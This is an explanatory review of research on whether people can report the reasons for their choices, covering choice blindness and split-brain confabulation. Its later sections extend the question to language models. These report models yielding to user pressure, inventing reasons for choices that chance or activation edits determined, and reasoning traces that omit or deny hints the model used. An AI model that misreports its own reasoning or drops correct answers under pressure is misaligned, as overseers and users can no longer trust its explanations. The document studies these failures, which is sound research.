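The results are correlations, which range from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

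| Judgment | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were right about what had affected their view of the applicant's intelligence, but the observers were right too (0.98). On the other three judgments, the readers' reports bore little relation to the real effects but were similar to the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same beliefs about causes. They proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

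The rule is sensible, but this test of it was crude. Each correlation rests on only five points, so it has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers also knew only how much the spilled coffee changed liking on average, not how much it changed any one reader's liking. A reader who said the spill made her like the applicant more could have been right about herself even if her answer didn't match the average.

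Smith and Miller raised a related objection in a 1978 reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*. In most of these experiments, each person experienced only one version of the situation, but the effect she had to report was a difference between versions. A shopper who sees the stockings in only one order cannot observe what she would have chosen in another.

Smith and Miller also thought that the 1977 article served partly to defend a theory from inconvenient evidence. In an insomnia experiment by Storms and Nisbett, people took a placebo after hearing that it would make them alert and speed up their heartbeat. They reported falling asleep 28% faster than on earlier nights. The theory was that they blamed the pill, rather than their worries, for their restlessness, which made the worries less upsetting. But they said they had forgotten about the pill, and gave other reasons for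 falling asleep faster, such as having got through an exam. If people have no access to their own reasoning, these denials no longer count against the theory.

This is a fair criticism of the theory about the pill, but it weakens the claim about stated reasons less. As Nisbett and Wilson had pointed out, something about the experimenters' instructions caused the difference, whatever the mental process was, and no participant mentioned it.

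Adair and Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective. They also argued that the data did not hold up once demand characteristics (cues to what a researcher expects) were considered. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner added that treating the similarity between participants' and observers' answers as evidence confounded the test. One problem is that two people can reach the same answer in different ways. For example, a reader might have noticed that the credentials impressed her, while an observer guessed that they would.

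### Knowing how you decided and knowing what caused it

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), published in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that many people have misread the stocking study. On its account, skeptics confuse the psychological causes of a mental process with the process itself, and introspection with reasoning or looking back.

For example, a shopper may know that she felt each pair, thought the last one was softest, and chose it, but have no idea why it felt softest. An interviewer who faults her for not mentioning the pair's position has shown that she doesn't know what caused her impression, but she may still be right about how she decided.

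This distinction helps to defend introspection, but it also means that accurate stated reasons can omit some of what moves a person. To predict what the shopper will buy next week, we would need to know about her tendency to choose items on the right, and an accurate account of how she decided would leave that out.

### Thinking aloud and explaining yourself

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on when people give it and what the researcher asks for. On their account, people can put into words whatever they are attending to, and only voicing their thoughts as they come should not change those thoughts. Shortly after a brief task, they can still remember much of what they were thinking. But if a researcher asks "Why did you choose that one?", the answer may never have gone through their minds, and they will then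 probably work one out.

Ericsson and Simon agreed that people often infer their reasons afterwards, but denied that this discredits what people say during a task. Participants in the stocking study gave their reasons after choosing, so the study provides little evidence about what people say while they choose.

Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) tested part of this account in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* They combined 94 studies of nearly 3,500 participants that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did the same task silently. Thinking aloud made almost no difference to how well people performed (a correlation of −0.03). People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than people who stayed silent. All kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

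Asking people to explain their thinking seems to change it, which fits Lombrozo's evidence on learning by explaining. Thinking aloud seems less likely to do this. But an unchanged score shows only that talking did not disturb the work, and people may still leave out something important. A shopper thinking aloud over the stockings would probably have talked at length about softness without mentioning the right-hand end of the table.

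### A hundred choices and nine attributes

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) discussed the 1977 article in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, a paper on how people fail to notice that someone has swapped the option they chose. They found it odd that perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies had no research programme continuing its work.

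Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, took up the question of weights with better tools. Their five studies included 1,144 people from the United States, of whom 723 made choices and 421 were observers. (Researchers have since given language models a similar test, which a later section covers.)

Each chooser made 100 choices between two options, which a table described on nine attributes. In two of the studies, the options were imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third, they were real films, and choosers had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. Choosers had to wait seven seconds before answering. Afterwards, they reported how much they had cared about each attribute and what method they had used to choose.

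Suppose Nadia takes part, and the homes differ in only three attributes. Each home has a score from 0 to 1 on each attribute, and each attribute has a weight that represents how much it counts in her choices.

| Attribute | Home A | Home B | Weight fitted to her choices | Weight she reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Kitchen | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Quiet street | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

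We value each home by multiplying each score by its fitted weight and adding the results. Home A comes to 0.72 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.83, and Home B to 0.32 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.62, so Nadia will usually choose A. Nobody can observe the weights directly, so a computer program finds the ones that best explain all 100 choices, allowing for some inconsistency.

The main score is the correlation between the two columns of weights. With $f_i$ for the fitted weight of attribute $i$, $s_i$ for the reported weight, and a bar for an average, it is

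$$r = \frac{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

Both of Nadia's columns have an average of 0.4. Her fitted weights differ from it by 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3, and her reported weights by 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3. This gives

$$r = \frac{0.08 - 0.01 + 0.09}{\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.14}} \approx 0.84$$

If Nadia had reported 0.3 for size and 0.8 for the kitchen, her score would have fallen to 0.04. If she had reported exactly half of every fitted weight, it would have been 1, because scaling all the weights equally doesn't change a correlation. Morris and colleagues therefore also measured the average gap between fitted and reported weights, which for Nadia is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 3, or about 0.13.

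Even with a score of 0.84, reported weights can predict the wrong choice. Nadia's reported weights give Home A a value of 0.69 and Home B 0.70, so they wrongly predict that she would choose Home B.

People also differ in how they turn weights into a choice. Nadia might look only at size and choose A. She might weight all three attributes equally, which would favour B by 1.8 to 1.6. Or she might count the attributes on which each home is better, which would favour B by two to one. Morris and colleagues fitted six methods: the full weighted sum and five combinations of three shortcuts like these. Only 40% of people used the full weighted sum. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, which probably distorted their estimates of how much people knew about their own choices.

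| Result | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average gap between weights | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| People who reported exactly the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation by naming it. Leaving these people out lowers the average correlations only slightly. People knew less about their method than about their weights. They described their method correctly two to three times as often as the roughly 17% expected from random guessing, but more than half still got some part of it wrong.

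Individual accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance. People's questionnaire ratings of how introspective they were did not reliably predict their accuracy, so they seem to be poor judges of how well they know their own minds.

The correlations were higher than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted higher. Senior faculty were the furthest off, at 0.32. But the experts' average prediction for the choice of method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

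### What choosers knew that observers did not

Morris and colleagues then ran a stricter version of the observer comparison. They paired each observer with one chooser and showed the observer every choice that person had made. To keep the observers' attention, they had them click on the option the chooser had picked and paid them, but not the choosers, a bonus for accurate reports.

The choosers still did better than the observers. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, so the observers averaged roughly 0.63 and 0.32. The choosers' reported weights also explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights for homes, and five times as much for films. Choosers were 24 to 35% more likely to name the right method.

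The observers' 0.63 shows that a fairly accurate report needn't involve introspection. But the choosers did better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people know about their choices only what an outsider could work out. These observers had far more information than the observers in 1977, who had only short descriptions.

The lead could still come from a different kind of private knowledge. Nadia may have known for years that she hates small rooms and repeated this after choosing. Morris and colleagues doubt that such knowledge explains much of the lead. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled their chooser in background did no better than other observers. But Nisbett and Wilson had asked for several controls, one of which was to have choosers state their weights before the task. These choosers never did, so they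 may have been repeating preferences they already knew.

Someone who only wants to learn Nadia's motive hardly needs to know whether she noticed her preference during the task or knew it already, but the difference matters if something unfamiliar is affecting her. Morris and colleagues suggest testing this by using subtle visual cues to change how people weigh the attributes, then checking whether they can report the change.

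### A less flattering result from school choice

Another recent study, *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), found people less accurate. Participants chose 14 times between three imaginary high schools, then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. Average correlations between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices ranged from 0.45 to 0.54. Parents of high-school-aged children did no better than a mixed group. The stated weights predicted a different school from the fitted ones in 16 to 21% of choices.

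Fourteen choices are too few to estimate weights precisely, so even someone with perfect self-knowledge would not score 1. To estimate how such a person would score, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated choosers who followed the stated weights exactly. The simulated choosers scored between 0.69 and 0.79 on average, so measurement error explains part of the shortfall but not all of it.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Morris and colleagues, who compared the nine weights within each person. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people with each other, one attribute at a time. For example, they tested whether people who said they cared more than others about graduation rates really did. A person can know that size matters more to her than the kitchen without knowing whether it matters more to her than to other people. Still, someone who read only Morris and colleagues would probably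 be too optimistic.

### How the results of 1977 and 2025 fit together

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The size of a home, printed in a labelled table, is easy to notice and an obvious reason for wanting it, so Nisbett and Wilson would have expected people to report it well. The position of a stocking is not an obvious or plausible reason for choosing it. Morris and colleagues shuffled the order of the attributes and the options, and did not ask people about position. They also excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time, a standard way to remove inattentive participants that would also have removed a shopper who almost always took the stockings on the right.

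The instructions may also have helped. Morris and colleagues told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to report it. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that their studies could not show what people might report under such conditions.

They had also accepted that people know their own intentions. If Nadia decides early on to choose the bigger home every time, she knows the rule because she adopted it. She knows more than an observer would, without having to watch her mind at work.

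The newer work weakens the case for the broader 1977 theory, but not for the experimental finding that people missed the effect of position. Nisbett and Wilson expected people's reports to be generally no more accurate than an observer's, with rare exceptions for private knowledge. But in repeated choices between options with clearly labelled attributes, people's reports usually seem to be more accurate than an observer's.

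### Motives that neither study tested

Neither study gave people much reason to hide anything. Nisbett and Wilson designed most of their situations not to threaten people's self-image, so that pride would not distort the answers. In the newer study, people had little reason to be ashamed of preferences such as wanting a large home or a film with a good plot. Morris and colleagues note that choices involving other people may be different, because a person might prefer not to know about her own prejudices, or might know about them and not want to say so. An employer who rejects an applicant because of his accent might, for either reason, say that the applicant lacked experience.

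The weights also don't show a person's motives, in the sense of lasting aims. Nadia may be right that size decided her choice of home, whether she wants the space for a piano or because her sister has just bought a bigger house. Some psychologists think people cannot report certain lasting aims, called implicit motives, and use indirect methods to look for them. If Nadia wants a large home out of envy and doesn't know it, her reported weight for size would be just as accurate.

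## Why do people and models defend choices they never made?

If Nadia is wrong about why she wants a large home, that is hard to prove, because nobody else knows her real reason either. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues got around this problem by asking people to explain choices they had never made. These people had turned down the options they were explaining, so no reason they gave could have made them choose those options.

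### A card trick with two faces

The experimenter showed each participant photographs of two women's faces, and the participant chose the more attractive one. Participants knew they would have to explain some of their choices, but not which ones. In three of each participant's trials, the experimenter used a hidden second card to swap the photographs, then showed the participant the rejected face and asked why they had chosen it.

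People objected at the time to only 13% of the swaps. Including swaps they first mentioned in the interview afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. For the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had not chosen. The researchers called this choice blindness.

In 2005, raters who did not know which choices had been swapped found no difference in certainty, detail or warmth between the reasons given for swapped and real choices. A year later, Johansson and colleagues made a closer comparison of 228 explanations of real choices and 163 explanations of swaps that participants had not reported, all from 80 new participants. People hedged, hesitated and laughed about equally often in both. One participant, explaining a swap, said that the face they had turned down reminded them of a good friend.

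When the experimenter encouraged people to talk for up to a minute, they used slightly more nouns (8.9% of words against 7.8%) and positive adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%) when discussing faces they had chosen than faces they had not. Neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005. The researchers made 47 such comparisons, so about two should reach statistical significance by chance alone.

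People's reasons for real choices may be accurate even if they resemble the reasons they give for swapped ones. The similarity therefore doesn't show that people make up their reasons for real choices too, although it is sometimes taken to. Some reasons for swapped choices may also be partly true. A man who says he likes big eyes may be right about his taste, even though the woman he is describing isn't the one he chose.

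### How many people noticed and said nothing?

The 2005 figures are based on the assumption that people who said nothing had noticed nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments from the University of Tübingen that tested this assumption by questioning people afterwards and measuring their pupils, which widen when a person is surprised.

In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer. On eight of the 30 trials, the screen then showed the wrong photograph for five seconds before they explained their choice. They reported 56% of these swaps while explaining. Later, the researchers told them about the swaps, showed them all the pairs again, and asked which had been swapped. The participants identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported earlier (83%), and wrongly picked fewer than one pair each on average.

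Ten of the 41 never reported a swap at the time. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen anyway. People who knowingly justify the wrong picture are playing along, not confabulating, because people who confabulate believe the reasons they give.

The second experiment used black-and-white faces, like the original, with 23 people. They reported 60% of the swaps at the time, but later picked out only 20 of the 68 they had not reported (29%). They may have noticed more of those 68, because they also failed to pick out almost half of the swaps they had reported, so they had probably forgotten many of the faces.

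In both experiments, people's pupils were wider after a swap than after a real choice, with no clear difference between swaps they reported at the time and swaps they did not. The Tübingen researchers conclude that people had noticed the swaps. Pärnamets and colleagues found a similar widening in 2023 but attributed it to extra mental effort without awareness. Pupil width alone cannot show which explanation is right, because the brain might register a mismatch without the person becoming aware of it.

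Participants can also pick out the swaps afterwards without having noticed them at the time. Suppose a woman remembers explaining a photograph of a barn but, on seeing the pair again, much prefers the lake. She could correctly infer that the barn was a swap even if she had noticed nothing when she explained it. This problem, which the researchers acknowledge, makes their claim to have "conclusive evidence" too strong. But at least three of the ten silent participants described the swaps before anyone had told them about the trick, and later inference does not easily account for that.

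### Politeness, trust and what survives

People might keep quiet because they don't want to accuse the experimenter of cheating. Remington, White and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* with 16 autistic and 21 non-autistic adults, reasoning that autistic people are less susceptible to social demands. The two groups showed choice blindness at equivalent rates.

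This is only weak evidence against the politeness explanation, because groups this small could hide a considerable difference. Hall and Johansson, who helped invent the method, also co-wrote the paper. Most of the silent participants in Tübingen said they thought the wrong picture was part of the experiment. The result doesn't rule out that explanation, because it doesn't depend on politeness.

In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments that varied how competent the experimenter seemed. People reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Doubt may have made them more willing to report what they had noticed, or it may have made them trust their own memory over the photograph in front of them. If the second explanation is right, many people in the original experiment reasonably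 but mistakenly concluded that their memory was wrong, because they had only a vague memory of a stranger's face to set against a photograph and a trustworthy-looking experimenter.

The best evidence that people really miss some swaps comes from telling them to look for swaps, which removes most reasons for keeping quiet about any they notice. *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) reports that people still missed some. It is a doctoral thesis supervised by Johansson, Hall and Pärnamets, and the manuscript describing the experiment was unpublished at the time.

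How much people care about a choice also seems to matter. In a 2016 study by Somerville and McGowan, children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of swaps. But when researchers secretly reversed adults' answers to moral questions, the adults objected to only a third to a half of the reversals, and some defended the opposite of what they had said.

Choice blindness therefore seems to be real, but the 2005 figures probably exaggerate how often people don't know what they chose. The criticism does less to weaken the finding that people can give fluent, specific reasons for a choice they did not make, and that listeners have trouble telling these from reasons for a real choice. This is true whether or not the speaker noticed the swap, so a confident, detailed reason is not good evidence that the reason affected the choice.

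### Split-brain patients and moral dumbfounding

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. According to Vogel's summary of research by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, these patients spontaneously make up stories to explain decisions based on information that the half that handles language cannot reach. In the best-known case, a patient called P.S. saw a chicken's claw on the side that reached his speaking half and a snowy scene on the other. His left hand, controlled by the other half, picked out a picture of a shovel. He said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga attributed such stories to an "interpreter" in the left half of the brain.

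P.S.'s story is a clearer case of confabulation than most in the face experiments, because he had nobody to be polite to and no false photograph to trust. But the evidence for the interpreter comes from a handful of patients, and some patients' brains may be less divided than researchers had assumed. In 2017, Yaïr Pinto and colleagues described two patients who could report, in speech or with either hand, that something had appeared on either side of their vision and where it was, but who could not compare things across the two sides. Researchers therefore need to check what a patient's speaking half could know before they call the patient's story a confabulation.

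Moral dumbfounding is almost the reverse of confabulation, because people admit they have no reasons for a judgment instead of inventing some. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret, and come to no harm. Most people said this was wrong. An interviewer then rebutted their reasons, for example by pointing out that there was no risk of a child. Many people admitted they had run out of reasons but did not change their minds, which suggests that their reasons had not produced the judgment.

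Edward Royzman and colleagues replied in 2015 that people's reasons had not been refuted, because many of their participants did not believe the siblings would be unharmed. Someone who thinks the siblings took a terrible risk with their relationship has a good reason to object, even if the story describes no harm. This weakens the claim that people hold such judgments without reasons, but it does not show whether the worry about harm produced their disapproval or came afterwards.

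### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the swap on both people and models. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI-written answers, making the kind of judgments AI companies collect to train their models. On four of the trials, the next page showed the answer the worker had rejected, with a heading that identified it as the one they had selected and a request to justify the choice.

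The workers objected to only 9% of the swaps. One worker had chosen an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The worker was then shown an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and praised it for being specific and accurate.

Workers noticed some of the other 91% of swaps too. A swap counted as detected only if the written justification explicitly said that this was the wrong answer, yet 40% of the workers showed some awareness of the swaps during or after the task. Some justifications described the answer the worker had originally chosen. The workers also agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, barely more than chance, so many of them may have had no strong preference to remember. Silent noticing matters for whether the workers were confabulating, but Wu argues that it makes no difference to a company collecting such judgments, because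 the wrong label enters its data either way.

Wu tested fifteen models from eight providers on 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose the better answer in a pair and explained why. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. A control condition used the same wording but named the answer the model had actually chosen, to separate the effect of the false statement from that of being asked again. In a third condition, Wu named the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider.

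Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. Pressure worked far better, and the median model gave in to it 91.4% of the time. (This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error had mixed the false statement with the pressure for the other two.)

Most of the models corrected a false statement about their choice, but abandoned the same choice when a user disagreed with it. The second result looks like deference, and it is not choice blindness because the user had described the choice correctly.

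Wu also tested whether the models relied on their earlier explanations by having them first answer with only a letter, A or B. This made four of the fifteen models significantly more likely to accept the false statement. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. But six models still almost always caught the error, and one became less likely to accept the statement. Wu concludes that models detect the error through shallow text matching rather than genuine self-monitoring. This may be true of the four models, but it doesn't describe all fifteen well.

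It is also unclear what genuine self-monitoring would add here. A person can remember a face without having written anything down, but all that remains of a model's earlier choice is the text of the conversation and whatever the network computes from it. A model should therefore check the text to find out what it chose. DeepSeek-R1 had less to check because Wu removed its reasoning trace from the conversation.

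### Explaining a choice that chance made

A model's choice may be decided by the random draw that helps pick its tokens. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) used this to study how models explain choices whose cause is known. Shkolnikov gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE".

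The models had not chosen anything at that point. The text was identical in every run, so the network's internal state was too, and any definite choice it contained would have been the same every time. But when Shkolnikov asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When the instructions stated that the secret choice was option 8, the model gave option 8 a probability of about 99.9%.

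Shkolnikov then used the random draw to pick an option and added it to the conversation. The model's later answers followed that option in about 99% of cases, and its explanations did too. If the draw had produced option 3 instead of option 8, the same network would have explained why it chose option 3.

A random number made the difference between 3 and 8, so no explanation of this kind can correctly attribute that difference to a reason in the model. An explanation could still be right about something else, such as why option 8 was likely to come up. Shkolnikov's scoring cannot be used to check this, because it recorded which option each explanation named, not whether the reason was good.

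In another condition, the instructions supplied both a choice and a reason for it (the option had an even number). The model then reported that reason. So models can repeat a reason from the conversation or produce one when none is supplied. A reader who sees only the explanation may not know which happened.

### Changing the request inside the network

Wu and Shkolnikov worked with visible text, whereas Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, left the text unchanged and altered the model's internal activity. For example, while a model processed a request for a haiku about a cellphone, Ou changed its activity to resemble what occurs before it writes about a quark.

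The model then reasoned about quarks and wrote a haiku about a quark. When told to repeat its request word for word, it said the request had been for a haiku about a quark. Across six open reasoning models and eight topics, the quoted request contained the planted topic in 47 of 48 model-topic combinations. Ou could reliably score the haikus from four of the models, and 95 of those 96 haikus were about the planted topic. Even after an added warning that named the real topic, only 3% of the haikus were about that topic alone.

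Some traces attributed the mismatch to the user. In one case, the user asked about a quark while the model's activity was altered towards antibiotics. The trace falsely stated that the user had first asked for a quark and then corrected the request to antibiotics. Ou compares this to choice blindness because the model gives a fluent explanation for an altered state without reporting the alteration.

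But these stories were the less common response in the model that Ou studied most closely. They appeared in 29% of the traces that followed a warning, and in 46% when the warning named the real topic. The rest stayed on the planted topic without any story. The effect was also weak in small tests on a model without reasoning training.

Ou considers whether the edit may have changed how the network read the request. The model's report would then be faithful to a corrupted input, like that of a man in tinted glasses who honestly calls a white wall yellow. Ou gives two arguments against this. First, the model still misquoted the request in seven of eight cases when the edit affected only the final instruction to quote it, leaving the request and the warning untouched. Second, when the wrong topic came from ordinary text instead of an edit, the same warning did correct it.

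These results show that the edit had more influence than the text, but they don't quite show that the model held a false belief. A strong edit might also distort what the network retrieves from earlier text. Ou has some evidence against this too. The edited model's attention to the real topic was two to three times its usual level, and blocking that attention did not change the haiku. The real topic seems to have been available to the network but outweighed later.

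P.S. resembles Ou's models more closely than the people choosing faces do. The speaking half of his brain had to explain the choice of a shovel without access to the snowy scene, and the models wrote about a topic whose source appeared nowhere in their text. The participants choosing faces, by contrast, had false evidence in front of them and could have compared it with their memory.

### Trusting a record or making up a memory

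Suppose a purchasing agent orders paper from B, and someone then changes the supplier in the agent's log to C. A manager starts a new conversation, shows the agent the log, and asks why it chose C. The agent has no other record of the order, so it has good reason to believe the log. Nadia would also believe she had signed a contract with her signature on it, even if she didn't remember doing so.

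When the agent accepts the log, it is trusting the available evidence. If it replies that C had the best delivery record, it goes beyond that evidence, because the log contains nothing about delivery. The agent has done nothing wrong if it offers this as a guess about why it probably chose C. But if it presents the guess as what it was thinking at the time, the reply works like a confabulation, whether or not a model can be sincere.

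Wu's false statements are a slightly different test, because the model's real choice was still in the conversation. A model that accepted the false statement ignored that evidence, perhaps because it gave more weight to the user's statement than to its own earlier answer.

An experiment could separate trust in the record from confabulation by controlling both the record and the agent's real reason. Following Shkolnikov, researchers could first establish that the agent chose B because B was cheapest. They could then change the logged choice to C, vary the conditions below, and let the agent answer "I can't tell" without penalty.

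| Condition | If the model is trusting its record | If the model is making up a memory |
|---|---|---|
| Only the false log remains | It accepts C and offers a reason as a guess | It accepts C and claims to recall its reason |
| Instructions say that a third of log entries are wrong | It accepts C less often | It accepts C about as often, with a reason |
| The original reason for choosing B is still in the conversation | It points out the conflict | It gives a new reason for choosing C |
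| The log describes another agent's order | It is equally cautious about both agents' reasons | It is more certain about its own reasons |

Researchers would also need to run every condition with a true log. Chat models often sound confident, so a model that never says "probably" may have learned to write that way. If it claimed to recall the reasons just as often when explaining another agent's order, the problem would be its general style rather than how it explains its own choices.

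Marchant and colleagues have already run a version of the test in the second row on people. Participants reported more mismatches when they had less reason to trust the experimenter, so trust probably accounts for part of choice blindness in people too.

Even a guess can be informative if it comes from the same network that made the choice. An agent with a fixed preference for fast delivery might correctly guess that delivery mattered, even if it has no record of the order. Researchers can test this by repeating the original choice many times with different delivery records, which they cannot do with Nadia because she would remember the first time.

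## Do reasoning traces report what moved the model?

Repeating a choice with one thing changed can also show whether a trace mentions what made the difference. Suppose a purchasing agent orders from B when a note beside B's quote reads "the manager likes this one", and orders from C when someone removes the note. The note affected the order, so we can check whether the trace mentions it. Researchers mostly run this test on multiple-choice questions, where a changed answer is easy to see.

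### How the hint test works

Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." They count how many reasoning traces mention the hint among the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.

With invented numbers, a model might switch to the hinted answer on 240 of 1,000 questions and mention the hint in 60 of those 240 traces. Its rate is then

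$$\frac{60}{240} = 25\%$$

The rate excludes the other 760 questions, because the hint made no visible difference to the answer. Some of the 240 may need to be excluded too, because random token sampling would change a few answers without any hint. If asking the plain question a second time produces the same switch on 40 questions, the hint probably caused only about 200 of the switches. If none of the 60 mentions came from those 40 accidental switches, the rate rises to 60/200, or 30%.

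Someone also has to decide what counts as a mention, since a trace might bring up the professor only to dismiss her. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used another model as the judge. Its labels matched their own reading of the traces 80% of the time, but most traces don't mention the hint, so a judge can score well by nearly always answering "no mention". Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. They repeated two of their analyses on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held.

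### How often models mention the hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter when it was wrong, wrote detailed arguments for it, and never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

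In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with hints that stated an answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another test that year, by James Chua and Owain Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned its hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model. The gap between DeepSeek-R1's two results suggests that the rate depends heavily on the hints and on how researchers count mentions.

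Zaman and Srivastava compared three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, an answer placed in the question's metadata (machine-readable labels attached to the text), and black squares that marked the correct option in four example questions and the suggested option in the real question. The traces of three small open models left out each kind of hint in at least 80% of cases, and left out the metadata and the squares in nearly all cases. Two larger models mentioned the hints somewhat more often, but their traces still left them out in about 65% of cases or more.

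Some traces deny that there was a hint, rather than just failing to mention it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models used a hint but wrote "I don't see any hints in this question".

All of these rates come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced the leading ones. The jump from 7% to 59% between two DeepSeek models shows that training can change the rate a lot, so the old rates may not apply to current models.

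Claude's 25% is hard to compare directly with Maier's experiment, in which fewer than a third of people mentioned the swinging cord. Maier questioned people persistently after they had solved the problem, whereas nobody asked Claude about the hint. Claude could also reread its hint while writing, but Maier's participants saw the cord swing only briefly. A fairer comparison would give people a hint while they thought aloud, then count how often they mentioned it.

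### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

People rarely plant wrong answers in the questions they ask, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for misleading traces without using hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. A model that gives the same answer to both questions must be wrong on one of them.

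Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In one trace, it reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no. When asked instead whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued in one trace that "south of" means little for places on different continents and again answered no, though the right answer was yes. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 99% of the time to the first and 63% of the time to the second.

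Arcuschin and colleagues set a fairly strict standard for counting a pair of questions as unfaithful. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model had to lean towards yes or no across all questions of that type, and it had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

| Model | Pairs that met the standard |
|---|---|
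| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 0.04% |

Claude's figure represents only two pairs. The figure rose slightly when the model was allowed a much longer trace. On some questions, the model declined to answer for lack of information after a short trace, but invented reasons for yes or no in a long one.

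These rates measure something different from the hint-test results, which look far worse. The hint test considers only answers that a known influence has changed, and measures how many of their traces omit that influence. The question pairs measure how often a strong, systematic contradiction appears among all the questions. DeepSeek-R1's 0.37% therefore doesn't mean that its other traces were accurate, because a model could answer both questions correctly by a route that its traces don't describe.

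The cause of the contradictions is also unclear. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model leans towards an answer first and then produces an argument for it. They found that the network's internal activity partly encodes this leaning before the trace begins. But they grant that the order of the words may instead affect which facts the model recalls. If so, each trace might accurately record how the model reached its answer and leave out only why those facts came up. The stocking shopper is in the same position if she knows that she chose the softest pair but not why it felt softest.

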